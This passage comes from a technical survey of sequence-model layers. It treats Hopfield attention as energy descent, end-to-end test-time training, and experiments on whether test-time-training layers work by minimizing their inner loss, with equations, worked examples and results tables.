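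They then replace H with its diagonal, which records only how strongly each key dimension has been active. In the two-pair example, this keeps the entries 1.36 and 0.64 and drops the 0.48 that describes the overlap between dimensions. Inverting a diagonal matrix takes one division per dimension, so no solver is needed. The approximation is reasonable if keys vary mostly along separate dimensions, which was fairly true of a trained DeltaNet they examined. The resulting layer resembles OSDN, which also gives each key dimension its own step size but adjusts it by gradient descent.

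The corrected version of Gated DeltaNet trains over 20% faster than MesaNet and about 10% slower than the original. In models with a billion parameters, the correction raised the average of eight mostly common-sense tests from 55.4% to 56.4% and retrieval from 33.9% to 35.0%. For KDA, the gains were 1.2 and 0.3 points. Tumma and colleagues found that the diagonal correction trained poorly in its pure form. They limit how far it can raise or lower each step size, for instance by keeping the step size between two-thirds and one and a half times the original, so the final layer departs from least squares in a second way.

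*Gated KalmaNet* (2025) keeps the full problem but solves it with Chebyshev iteration, which von Oswald and colleagues had already used to explain how the layers of a deep Transformer could approximate least squares. The method needs more steps when the matrix stretches some directions much more than others. If the largest stretch is 51 times the smallest, the error shrinks by about a quarter per step, and roughly 0.4% of it remains after 20 steps.

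The same mathematics also appears in ordinary training. Gradient descent updates a linear layer with outer products, so the sum of these updates amounts to linear attention over the training examples. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) shows that replacing this sum with the Mesa layer's solution gives exactly FOOF, an existing optimizer that trains networks quickly because it includes the inverse matrix that linear attention lacks.

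## Hopfield attention as energy minimization

Most of the layers so far optimize the memory's weights so that each key returns the right value. A Hopfield network keeps its stored patterns fixed during reading and optimizes a state instead. The state starts at the query and moves downhill on an energy function until it settles near a stored pattern. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that one step of a modern Hopfield network has the same form as softmax attention. If this made attention an optimizer, almost every current language model would contain an optimizer that its designers hadn't thought of as one.

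### Recall as descent

The network that John Hopfield published in 1982 is an associative memory, which returns a whole stored pattern when given a damaged copy of it. It has N units, each in state +1 or −1, and a connection of strength Jᵢⱼ between each pair. To store patterns, the network adds up their outer products, which is also how linear attention writes. The energy is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time, setting it to the sign of h, the summed influence of all the other units on it. Flipping a unit from state s changes the energy by 2sh. A unit flips only when s and h have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

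*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains that this proof requires symmetric connections and units that update one at a time. If two units push each other towards opposite states and both start at +1, updating them together makes both alternate between −1 and +1 forever. The network can also settle into a state that is not a stored pattern, such as a majority vote of three stored patterns. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units storing 18 random patterns perfectly recovered one of them from a copy with 28% of its entries flipped. In large networks of N units, recall of random patterns breaks down at about 0.138N patterns, which would be about 55 for 400 units.

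Later designs raised this limit by using an energy that falls much more for one close match than for many partial matches. If the energy raises each match to the power n, the network can store a number of patterns proportional to Nⁿ⁻¹. With an exponential function, the number reaches 2^(N/2), although at that load the network no longer corrects errors in its input.

### The continuous version

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential design to patterns and states made of ordinary real numbers, so that it could serve as a layer in a trained network. For stored patterns xᵢ, a state ξ and a positive number β, the energy is

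E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant

For large β, the first term is close to minus the largest dot product between the state and any pattern. The second term stops the state from growing without limit. If the patterns are the columns of a matrix X, the gradient is ξ − X softmax(β Xᵀξ). A gradient step of size 1 cancels the old state and leaves

ξ ← X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The new state is a weighted average of the patterns, with most weight on those that best match the old state.

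This update can never raise the energy. As with the single-number memory at the start, a step lowers a smooth function if its size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The term ½|ξ|² has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The energy subtracts the logarithm of the sum, which curves upwards, so this term can only reduce the curvature. Any step size below 2 therefore works for any patterns and any β, and the update uses 1. Villatoro (2026), in *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics*, proves that a step of size θ lowers the energy by at least ½θ(2 − θ) times the squared length of the gradient, a bound that is largest at θ = 1.

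For the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β = 4 and a start at (0.6, 0.4), the softmax converts the scores 2.4 and 1.6 into weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

| Updates | State | Energy, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | −0.433 |
| 1 | (0.69, 0.31) | −0.453 |
| 2 | (0.82, 0.18) | −0.486 |
| 3 | (0.93, 0.07) | −0.503 |
| Limit | (0.98, 0.02) | −0.505 |

The state stops just short of (1, 0) because the softmax always gives the other pattern some weight. A larger β speeds up recall, and with β = 20 a single update reaches (0.98, 0.02). With β below 2, the two energy minima merge, and every starting state converges to the average, (0.5, 0.5).

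One Hopfield update is exactly one read of softmax attention if each key also serves as its own value and β is the usual scaling factor of 1/√d for d-dimensional keys. Attention stops after this one update, so in the example it would return (0.69, 0.31), and the energy would have fallen by less than a third of the possible amount.

### Optimizing a state instead of weights

A delta-rule or TTT layer optimizes weights that persist from token to token, so each step affects the layer's output for later queries. Hopfield attention optimizes a state that lasts for a single read, so the next query starts afresh. A new token changes the energy because the layer adds the token's key to the stored patterns, but storing the key involves no optimization.

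The Hopfield energy also differs as an inner objective because it contains no target value, unlike the squared error of a delta-rule layer. Low energy means the state resembles a stored pattern, whether or not that pattern is the right one. MesaNet's solver also adjusts a query at reading time, but its result is the same as reading from the weight matrix that best fits the stored values.

### Storage capacity

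Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of patterns the continuous network can store grows exponentially with the patterns' dimension d. The theorem assumes random patterns of equal norm. A pattern counts as stored if the ball around it doesn't overlap the other patterns' balls and contains a single fixed point, to which the network converges from every start within the ball. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) patterns, where c depends mainly on β and the patterns' norm.

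The guaranteed number of patterns can be small. The paper computes c for two cases with β = 1 and p = 0.001. In 20 dimensions, with patterns of length 13, c is 3.15 and the formula guarantees about 7 patterns. In 75 dimensions, with patterns of length 8.6, c is 1.37 and the formula guarantees about 11. Tripling the length in the second case raises the guarantee to about 37 million. Longer patterns help because they widen the gap between a pattern's dot product with itself and its dot products with the others. This gap also determines how quickly recall works. Another theorem shows that for well-separated patterns, a single update lands exponentially close to the resting point.

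The keys in a trained model are not random, and they are not always well separated. For each attention head in BERT, an early Transformer language model, Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens made up 90% of the attention weight. Most heads averaged over groups of tokens, and many in the lower layers averaged over more than half the text. In Hopfield terms, these heads operate near an energy minimum shared by several similar patterns or by all of them.

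The network keeps every pattern in full rather than compressing it, so its storage grows with the number of patterns, just as attention's memory grows with the length of the text. Dehghani warns against reading exponential capacity as an exponential amount of data packed into a fixed number of weights.

### A block that descends one energy

The Hopfield account covers a single query moving among fixed patterns. But in a Transformer, every token supplies both a query and a key, and each layer changes all the tokens. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a block that lowers a single energy for all tokens together. The network applies this block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers.

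The energy has two parts. The attention part is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. The other part is the energy of a Hopfield network with learned patterns, which replaces the usual feed-forward layer. This energy is low when a token looks like typical content.

Because each token's key also appears in the energy terms of the other tokens, the gradient of the attention part has two terms. The first is ordinary attention, except that the block computes the values from the keys and the query matrix instead of using a separate value matrix. The second pulls each token towards the queries of the tokens that attend to it. Standard attention lacks this second term, but Hoover and colleagues show that without it, repeated updates are not guaranteed to lower the energy. Their proof covers continuous updates, which the network approximates in small steps.

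The network was trained to complete images with half of their patches hidden. After 12 steps, it filled in plausible textures and object boundaries. It also did well at finding anomalous nodes in graphs and at classifying graphs.

This design doesn't carry over directly to text prediction, because the extra term would let a token change in response to later tokens, revealing the words the model is supposed to predict. *NRGPT* (2025) instead gives each token its own energy, which depends on the states of other tokens, and updates the tokens by repeatedly applying one block. Its experiments cover nested arithmetic and language modelling on Shakespeare and web text.

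### Separate keys and values

*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) concludes that every attention head implicitly minimizes the Hopfield energy. But its derivation sets the values equal to the keys, whereas ordinary Transformers compute them with separate matrices. To allow the values to differ from the keys, Ramsauer and colleagues first multiplied the updated state by a matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key. The output is then an energy-lowering step followed by a linear map into another space. They then replaced the product of the key matrix and this added matrix with a freely learned value matrix, which gives standard attention. Values can now carry information that the keys lack, and the output need not correspond to any step that lowers the energy.

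Even the translation from keys to values can raise the energy if the output becomes the next state. Suppose the values in the example are the keys rotated by a quarter turn, (0, 1) and (−1, 0). From (0.6, 0.4), attention then returns (−0.31, 0.69), which raises the energy from −0.433 to −0.408. Repeatedly feeding the output back in leads to a fixed point at (−0.98, 0.02), where the energy is 0.46.

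Some other energy might still fit, but a function can be the gradient of an energy only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, and training doesn't enforce this. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) says that a map with asymmetric weights at first seems hard or impossible to interpret as a gradient, but suggests that symmetric weights may lose little if the network is wide enough.

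Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, gives cases in which no energy can exist. The model has three tokens that move continuously around an ellipse under fixed attention matrices. If the value matrix has a rotating part strong enough to leave no direction unchanged, three tokens that start at the same point circle together forever. An energy that fell whenever the tokens moved would be lower after a full circle, which is impossible because the tokens are back where they started and the energy depends only on their positions. The model does have an energy if the combined query-key matrix is symmetric and matches the value matrix, but arbitrary learned matrices will rarely meet this condition. The result therefore rules out a single energy for attention in general. It doesn't show how far any trained model departs from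 having one, because real Transformers apply a limited number of layers with different weights.

*YuriiFormer* (2026) makes the weaker claim that attention is a gradient step on an interaction energy "modulated by two learnable transformations". This covers more layers but doesn't guarantee that the step lowers the energy, because an unrestricted transformation can turn a descent direction into an ascent direction.

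Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, asked what attention would lose if designers enforced its match with energy minimization. A Transformer adds the output of attention to the token instead of replacing the token. This addition is exactly a gradient step on the Hopfield energy without the ½|ξ|² term, if each head uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and outputs. Without that term, the energy has no lower bound, and neither does the dot-product loss behind linear attention.

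In language models with hundreds of millions of parameters, this sharing halved the number of attention parameters and raised perplexity only slightly. Attention can work well as a true energy step, at least at this scale. Ordinary attention need not be such a step, because its matrices can differ. Rotary position encoding, a common method of marking word order, complicates the energy, and Xu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler encoding.

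### When one step is enough

A single step usually stops far from the minimum, which seems to count against calling attention a minimizer. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found tasks for which it is best to stop after that step. In these tasks, the model receives many clean samples from a distribution and one noisy sample, and has to estimate the noisy sample's clean value. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible clean values, weighted by their probability given the noisy sample.

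For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the weight of a possible original x is proportional to exp(−|x − ξ|²/2σ²), where ξ is the noisy sample. If all the originals have the same norm, only x·ξ varies between them, so the weights are a softmax of βx·ξ with β = 1/σ². One attention step then computes the best estimate, apart from the error due to having finitely many clean samples.

The two-pattern example fits this case, with β = 4 giving a noise variance of ¼. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were equally likely to be the original before the observation, then observing (0.6, 0.4) makes (1, 0) 69% likely. The expected squared error is 0.44 for the observation itself and 0.43 after one step, but it rises to 0.46 after two steps and 0.59 at the limit. After the first step, the energy keeps falling but the estimate gets worse, because the state moves close to (1, 0) as if that pattern were nearly certain, when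 its probability is only 69%.

Smart and colleagues trained one-layer networks on samples from random subspaces, spheres and clusters. From random starting weights, the networks came close to the lowest possible error in all three tasks. After training, their combined matrices were close to multiples of the identity matrix, so training produced the match between keys and values that the energy requires. The networks were small and the tasks were chosen to suit a single layer, and Smart and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks. The result supports taking a single descent step but not minimizing the energy, since the step is optimal only if the descent stops there.

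*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) explains more generally why further steps can do harm. One Hopfield update removes the part of the query orthogonal to all the stored patterns. Repeating the update around well-separated patterns sends all nearby queries to the same fixed point, so the output no longer reflects how they differed. This suits a memory that should return a stored item, but a Transformer often needs details of the query in its output. When Sargolzaei repeated trained attention until it converged, retrieval accuracy fell almost to chance. Training the network with the repetition in place also failed.

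The layer can instead make a second pass, with its own matrices, that attends to the difference between the input and the first pass's output. On two small text datasets, this lowered perplexity by about 6%, more than a standard model of the same size did.

Xu and colleagues found that applying the same step twice consistently beat applying it once, and some of their two-step models outperformed standard attention with fewer parameters. Their layer adds each step to the token, so it doesn't discard the query as a pure Hopfield update does, and they trained the models with both steps in place. Three or more steps brought no consistent further gain, which they attribute to the difficulty of training through a longer chain of updates.

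## End-to-end test-time training on the prediction loss

In all the designs so far, the inner loop has its own objective, such as the squared error on key-value pairs or the Hopfield energy, and only the outer loop uses the network's prediction loss. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) removed this separate objective in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their method, TTT-E2E, updates the fast weights by taking gradient steps on the model's error in predicting the text it is processing. These fast weights are some of the network's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the feed-forward layers that process each token separately in an ordinary Transformer.

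### Dynamic evaluation and Fast Weight Layers

Training a language model on the text it is predicting is an older technique called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts a segment of text, takes a gradient step on its prediction loss for that segment, and uses the updated weights for the next one. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) found that these updates raise the probability the model assigns to patterns that recur in a text. But the model's original training optimizes the weights to predict well without these updates, rather than to improve quickly from them.

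In *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (2022), Clark, Guu and colleagues included the updates in training. Their Fast Weight Layer is a small network placed after the last attention layer. It computes the gradient of the prediction loss for every token at its starting weights, then processes each token with weights adjusted by the gradients from earlier tokens. Because all the gradients come from the starting weights, the adjustment amounts to linear attention with error gradients as values.

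On Wikipedia text, this layer lowered the perplexity of Transformer-XL from 18.1 to 16.6. Dynamic evaluation of the whole network reached 16.4 but processed only 510 tokens per second instead of 1,340. In a smaller Transformer, using the updates only in the finished model lowered perplexity on development data from 25.1 to 24.1, while using them during training as well lowered it to 22.4. Early experiments suggested that the benefit shrinks in larger models. Tandon and colleagues report that placing fast weights between attention layers, not just at the end, was critical for keeping the gain over larger models.

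### The inner loop, chunk by chunk

TTT-E2E starts from a Transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, and cuts the text into chunks of 1,000. Let Lᵢ(W) be the average prediction loss on chunk i with fast weights W. The model predicts the first chunk with its starting weights W₀. It then computes the gradient of L₁ and takes one step:

W₁ = W₀ − η∇L₁(W₀)

It predicts the second chunk with W₁, takes a step on L₂ to get W₂, and so on. As in other chunked designs, attention covers the text within a chunk, so its window must be at least as long as a chunk. When generating text, the model takes a step on its own output each time that output fills a chunk.

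Test-time training updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Updating the attention, normalization or embedding layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. In a 24-block model, updating six blocks was enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating one or three was not enough, and updating twelve brought little further improvement.

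Without a separate loss in each layer, one gradient has to run from the network's output back through all the updated blocks. Updating many blocks therefore takes a lot of compute, so Tandon and colleagues updated fewer blocks and gave each a larger memory. A 760-million-parameter model built this way had five times as many fast weights as one with small memories in every block, and it processed a prompt in half the time.

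### Training through the updates

The outer loop runs the same inner steps on every training text. It counts the loss on each chunk before the model has learned from that chunk, and adjusts W₀ and the fixed layers to reduce the average over n chunks:

[L₁(W₀) + L₂(W₁) + … + Lₙ(Wₙ₋₁)] / n

To improve W₀, the outer loop needs to know how it affects the later terms. With a single fast weight, the chain rule gives the slope of the second term, L₂(W₁), with respect to W₀:

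L₂′(W₁) × (1 − ηL₁″(W₀))

L₁″ is the curvature, or second derivative, of the first chunk's loss. It appears because changing the starting weight also changes the first step. For example, with a step size of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, raising W₀ by 1 raises W₁ by only 0.5. The third term has two such factors, and each later term has one more, so the outer loop must backpropagate through every update.

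Tandon and colleagues tested this training on a small Transformer without attention, which could predict each token only from the one before unless its weights were updated. They used texts of 128 tokens and updated the weights after every token. The updates helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but when the starting weights had been trained for the updates, the model predicted almost as well as a Transformer with full attention.

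### The same loss on different tokens

Both loops of TTT-E2E use the next-token prediction loss, but their objectives differ. The step from W₀ to W₁ follows the gradient of L₁, the loss on tokens the model has already seen. The outer loss includes L₁(W₀) and L₂(W₁) but never L₁(W₁), so an inner step lowers the outer loss only if it helps the model predict later tokens.

Suppose the loss is ½(W − 6)² on the first chunk and ½(W − 2)² on the second. From W₀ = 3, a gradient step with learning rate 0.5 gives W₁ = 4.5. This cuts the loss on the first chunk from 4.5 to 1.125 but raises the loss on the second from 0.5 to 3.125, so the step improves the inner objective and worsens the outer one. If many training texts were like this, the outer loop would change the starting weights or the fixed layers to make such steps less harmful.

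Updating on text already seen usually helps predict later text, because documents repeat words and topics. But Clark and colleagues found that their layer made predictions slightly worse for a token's first appearance in a text and better for repeats. The layer still helped overall, since about 70% of the tokens were repeats. The two objectives also differ in scope, because the inner one covers a single text and the outer one is an average over the training texts. Using the same loss formula in both loops therefore doesn't guarantee inner alignment.

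### Performance and cost

The largest TTT-E2E model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. Tandon and colleagues first trained it on web texts of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned separate versions on books at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They compared it with full attention and with Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and a key-value TTT design, each combined with the same 8,000-token attention window.

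TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length and kept about the same lead up to 128,000 tokens. The other three fell behind full attention as the texts grew longer. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E also processed a prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention.

A smaller experiment, using 760-million-parameter models and 8,000-token texts, measured the effect of the new inner loss. Attention alone had a loss of 2.827, and the key-value TTT design reached 2.818. Replacing the key-value losses with the prediction loss lowered this to 2.806, and the final TTT-E2E design reached 2.805. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from changing the inner loss.

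TTT-E2E trained 1.2 times faster than full attention at a context length of 128,000 tokens but 3.4 times slower at 8,000, where most training usually takes place. NVIDIA, whose researchers helped develop the method, attributes the slowdown to the standard interface of FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, which does not support gradients of gradients. NVIDIA suggests writing a custom program or starting from an ordinary trained Transformer.

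In *GradLev*, Liu and Liu (2026) train a second network to predict the inner gradients for all tokens at once, so that the main model can learn to update after every token while still training in parallel. So far the benefit is tiny. In a 300-million-parameter model with one updated MLP, the loss was 2.5707 with updates after every token, 2.5726 with updates every 256 tokens, and 2.5733 with no updates.

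TTT-E2E is also poor at exact recall. In one test, the 3-billion-parameter models had to find a passkey hidden in a long text:

| Text length (tokens) | Share of text in the attention window | Full attention | Window only | Gated DeltaNet | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
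| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

All the models except those with full attention found the passkey about as often as it would fall inside the window by chance, so the gradient steps evidently stored almost nothing of it. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which discards details that seem irrelevant.

### Where the lead over full attention comes from

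Most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention comes from tokens early in the text. TTT-E2E is already ahead in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because TTT-E2E's starting weights only need to suit the first chunk, while fixed weights must suit the whole text.

In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the lead stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens, although the model updates every 1,000. They also estimate that the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 52% more memory per text than full attention at this length. The extra memory can't explain the lead before the first update, because the fast weights don't yet contain anything from the text.

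The updates matter more once text has left the attention window. At 128,000 tokens, the model with window attention alone had the highest loss of those compared, and TTT-E2E had the lowest. TTT-E2E retains information from the distant text mainly through its fast weights, though they don't preserve passkeys.

Lee and colleagues suspect that a fixed inner loss and a fixed gradient rule limit what a model can learn from a few examples. They instead refine the stored keys and values by periodically running the network again over recent text, without an inner loss. With one extra pass, a 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted unfamiliar code as well as the ordinary version did with 2.1 times as much preceding text, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. However, the extra pass doubled the training computation. They also did not train a TTT-E2E model for comparison.

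### Adding fast weights to existing models

TTT-E2E models have so far been trained from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds fast weights to pretrained language models by updating the last matrix of their MLPs. The architecture stays the same, but the model needs further training to use the updates.

Only the target connects the inner loss to next-token prediction. If z is the input to the matrix W, the loss for each token is −v·(Wz), the dot-product loss of linear attention. The target v is a learned mixture of the embeddings (input vectors) of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. The layer adds each chunk's products ηvzᵀ to W for use in later chunks. Unlike a gradient step on the prediction loss, this update doesn't depend on how well the model predicted the next token, so the layer can compute the updates for all chunks in parallel.

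Feng and colleagues prove that a target containing the next token can help a model repeat a pair of words it has seen before. When the first word appears again, the stored write raises the score of the word that followed it earlier. A target containing only the current token has almost no such effect. The proof assumes that different words have nearly orthogonal embeddings and that a repeated word produces a similar z each time.

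Qwen3-4B was trained on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the fast weights. On the RULER retrieval tests, the fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000 and from 41.7% to 43.9% at 256,000. At 4,000 tokens, they lowered it by half a point. At 64,000 tokens, they also raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.1 points and that of Qwen3-14B by 2.7 points.

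Ouyang and colleagues, whose target is the layer's own input at the next position, avoid gradients of the full prediction loss in their method, TTT-NTP, because these are expensive and hard to compute in parallel. Their comparison with In-Place TTT used texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the table gives average RULER scores in percent:

| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
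|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT did worse than every released model. But for the three larger models, most of the decline came from the further training, which lowered their scores even without fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues also trained on at most 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Feng and colleagues used.

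The exact squared-error solution that TTT-NTP uses after training also contributes to its lead. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced this solution with a single write over the prompt, using the dot-product loss from training, Llama's average fell from 59.7% to 12.6%. The most frequent input directions dominated that write. During training, the same loss had produced many small writes, and the rest of the network had adapted to them.

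## Whether the inner loop works by minimizing its loss

Designers usually justify a more elaborate inner loop by arguing that it fits the memory more closely to the text's keys and values. The evidence for this argument is mixed so far. MesaNet's exact solution raised recall by a few points but barely changed perplexity, and the larger OSDN model minimized its inner loss far better than DeltaNet but predicted text no better. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more stringently in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* by training layers whose inner loop increases the loss.

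### Reversing the inner gradient

Liu and colleagues worked with two existing designs, LaCT and ViTTT. They used LaCT, the large-chunk TTT layer, in a language model with 760 million parameters and a view-synthesis model with 114 million. ViTTT is a 90-million-parameter image classifier whose fast weights form a small gated network and a convolution. Both designs use the dot-product loss −f(k)·v, where f is the memory.

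In the reversed models, each inner step moves the fast weights up the gradient instead of down, which raises the inner loss. Liu and colleagues trained these models from scratch, so the slow weights could adapt to the reversal.

| Version | Language (perplexity) | View synthesis (dB) | Classification (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
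| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Gradient ascent did slightly better than gradient descent on language and classification and slightly worse on view synthesis. Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers don't work by memorizing which value belongs to which key.

The last row of the table tests retrieval by having the layer read its memory with the token's key instead of its query, which again changed little. In standard attention this substitution seriously harms performance, because every token then matches itself best. Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model and found that they occupy clearly different regions, so the model reads its memory with inputs unlike those it used to write to it.

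For the language model, replacing the query with the key is weaker evidence against retrieval than it seems. LaCT reads from its memory before it writes the current chunk, so the memory doesn't yet contain the token's own key. Reading with that key returns values stored under similar earlier keys, which is still retrieval. The result shows that the layer doesn't need a separate query.

In a third test, Liu and colleagues took trained models and increased the number of inner steps. The inner loss usually fell, but both language modelling and view synthesis got steadily worse. If a closer fit made the memory more useful, extra steps should have helped, or at least done no harm. However, the slow weights had adapted to a memory trained with fewer steps, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this mismatch.

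ParaTTT shows that the effect of extra refinement rounds depends on how many rounds the model was trained with. Extra rounds harmed a model trained with two, but when Loo and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter model with five, its fact retrieval rose from 41.9% to 45.0%. Its success rate at finding hidden items also rose from 32.6% to 40.1% in 4,000-token texts, but fell from 16.0% to 5.8% at 32,000 tokens.

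### Why the reversal does no harm here

With a linear memory and the dot-product loss, a descent step adds βvkᵀ to the memory and an ascent step subtracts it. Starting from zero, the memory built by ascent is always the exact negative of the one built by descent, so it stores the same information. If the descent memory returns 6 for some key, the ascent memory returns −6, and the next matrix in the network can learn to flip the sign back. Alternatively, the slow weights can learn to produce −v in place of v, so that each ascent step adds βvkᵀ, just as descent did with v.

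*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) extends this argument to memories with several layers, like LaCT's. The gradient for the last layer's weights doesn't depend on those weights, while the gradient for the hidden layers is proportional to the last layer's weights and so changes sign when they do. Suppose one memory ascends the loss and another descends it, starting with the same hidden weights but opposite last-layer weights. Their hidden weights stay identical throughout the text and their last layers stay exact opposites, so the memories' outputs differ only in sign. Negating the matrix that processes the memory's output in one network makes the two networks' outputs identical.

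Every reversed network of this kind therefore has an ordinary counterpart that computes the same thing. The proof requires that the last layer have no bias term and that any further operations on the gradients or weights preserve the symmetry, as momentum and weight normalization can. Training might still find one version more easily than the other, but one would expect similar scores, and these can't show that the layer has no memory.

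The classification result is also harder to interpret because the ascent option in the ViTTT code that Hu inspected reverses the updates of the gated network but not those of the convolution. One of the classifier's two memories was therefore still descending its loss.

### Squared error behaves differently

The delta rule's write contains the memory's own answer, so reversing it has another effect. An ascent step on the squared error is

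S ← S − β(v − Sk)kᵀ

For a key of length one, the memory's new answer is Sk − β(v − Sk). Subtracting this from v gives

new error = (1 + β) × old error

Descent multiplies the error by 1 − β. Hu gives the same two factors.

Training can't turn the ascent step back into the delta rule by changing the sign of the values. With −v, the ascent step becomes S + β(v + Sk)kᵀ, which adds the new value correctly but also adds the old answer, Sk, which the delta rule would subtract. Flipping the sign of the key doesn't help either, because the key appears twice in βSkkᵀ and the two sign changes cancel.

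The next table shows what a memory returns after repeated writes of the same pair. The memory starts empty, the key has length one, the value is 1 and β is 0.01.

| Number of writes | Dot product, descent | Dot product, ascent | Squared error, descent | Squared error, ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.096 | −0.105 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.63 | −1.70 |
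| 1,000 | 10.00 | −10.00 | 1.00 | about −21,000 |

The two columns are exact mirror images for the dot-product loss. They are nearly so for the squared error while the writes are few and small, but with more or larger writes, ascent diverges.

A forget gate could contain the growth. If the gate α shrinks the memory before each write, ascent multiplies the old answer by α(1 + β), which must stay below 1 to prevent growth. With β = 0.01, a gate of 0.99 is just low enough. With β = 0.5, the gate would have to be below two-thirds, which would erase nearly everything else in the memory within a few tokens.

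Hu trained a small classifier from scratch with gradient descent in the inner loop, and another with gradient ascent. In each episode, the network sees 12 labelled examples from eight classes, writes them to a linear memory with the squared-error loss and β = 0.35, and then classifies a new example. Over three runs, descent averaged 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. Ascent clearly hurt accuracy, though the network still learned a good deal. An episode contains only one or two examples of a typical class, so the errors have little chance to compound. A task with many more writes would be a more demanding test.

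Hu also reversed the gradient in released TTT-Linear models without retraining them. Perplexity rose from 12.77 to 2,596 in the 760-million-parameter model and from 11.34 to 1,530 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These networks depend on the direction of their inner steps, but this doesn't conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, because retraining lets the slow weights adapt and Hu's test did not.

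Liu and colleagues expect their findings to extend to Titans and Atlas, which they did not test. The sign-flip result is less likely to extend to them, because both designs use squared error. The study also leaves out end-to-end designs such as TTT-E2E.

### Rewriting the memory as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer another account of what the inner loop does. Suppose the memory's last layer is a matrix W without a bias, so that f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for the hidden layers. One gradient step on a key k adds gφ(k)ᵀ to W. The vector g is −η times the derivative of the loss with respect to the memory's output. After many tokens, W is its starting value W₀ plus the sum of these products, and the output for a query q is

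W₀φ(q) + Σ gᵢ(φᵢ(kᵢ)·φ(q))

Apart from the starting term, this is linear attention with φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys, gᵢ as the values and φ(q) as the query. The theorem holds for any differentiable inner loss, and momentum only rescales the values.

The theorem covers so many layers because it puts few restrictions on the transformed inputs, so a layer can fit its formula and still correct its errors at every step. For the delta rule, gᵢ is β(vᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁kᵢ), which depends on everything already in the memory. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the second value is 0 but its transformed value is −0.6, which is the error correction. As Loo and colleagues point out, the hidden layers can also change as the text goes on, so φᵢ can differ from token to token.

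Some layers don't fit the theorem exactly. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents writing the memory as a simple sum. Muon causes a similar problem, which they overlook when they apply it to each token's write separately. In one dimension, Muon keeps only the sign of a gradient. Applying it separately to gradients of 3 and −1 gives 1 and −1, which add up to 0, but applying it to their sum, 2, gives 1. The original TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP also fall outside the theorem, because they normalize the memory's output and so don't end in a linear layer.

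Linear attention is itself gradient descent on the dot-product loss, so a layer shown to be a form of linear attention can still be taking gradient steps. The dispute is over whether these layers perform well because those steps reduce the inner loss.

### Stripping LaCT down to linear attention

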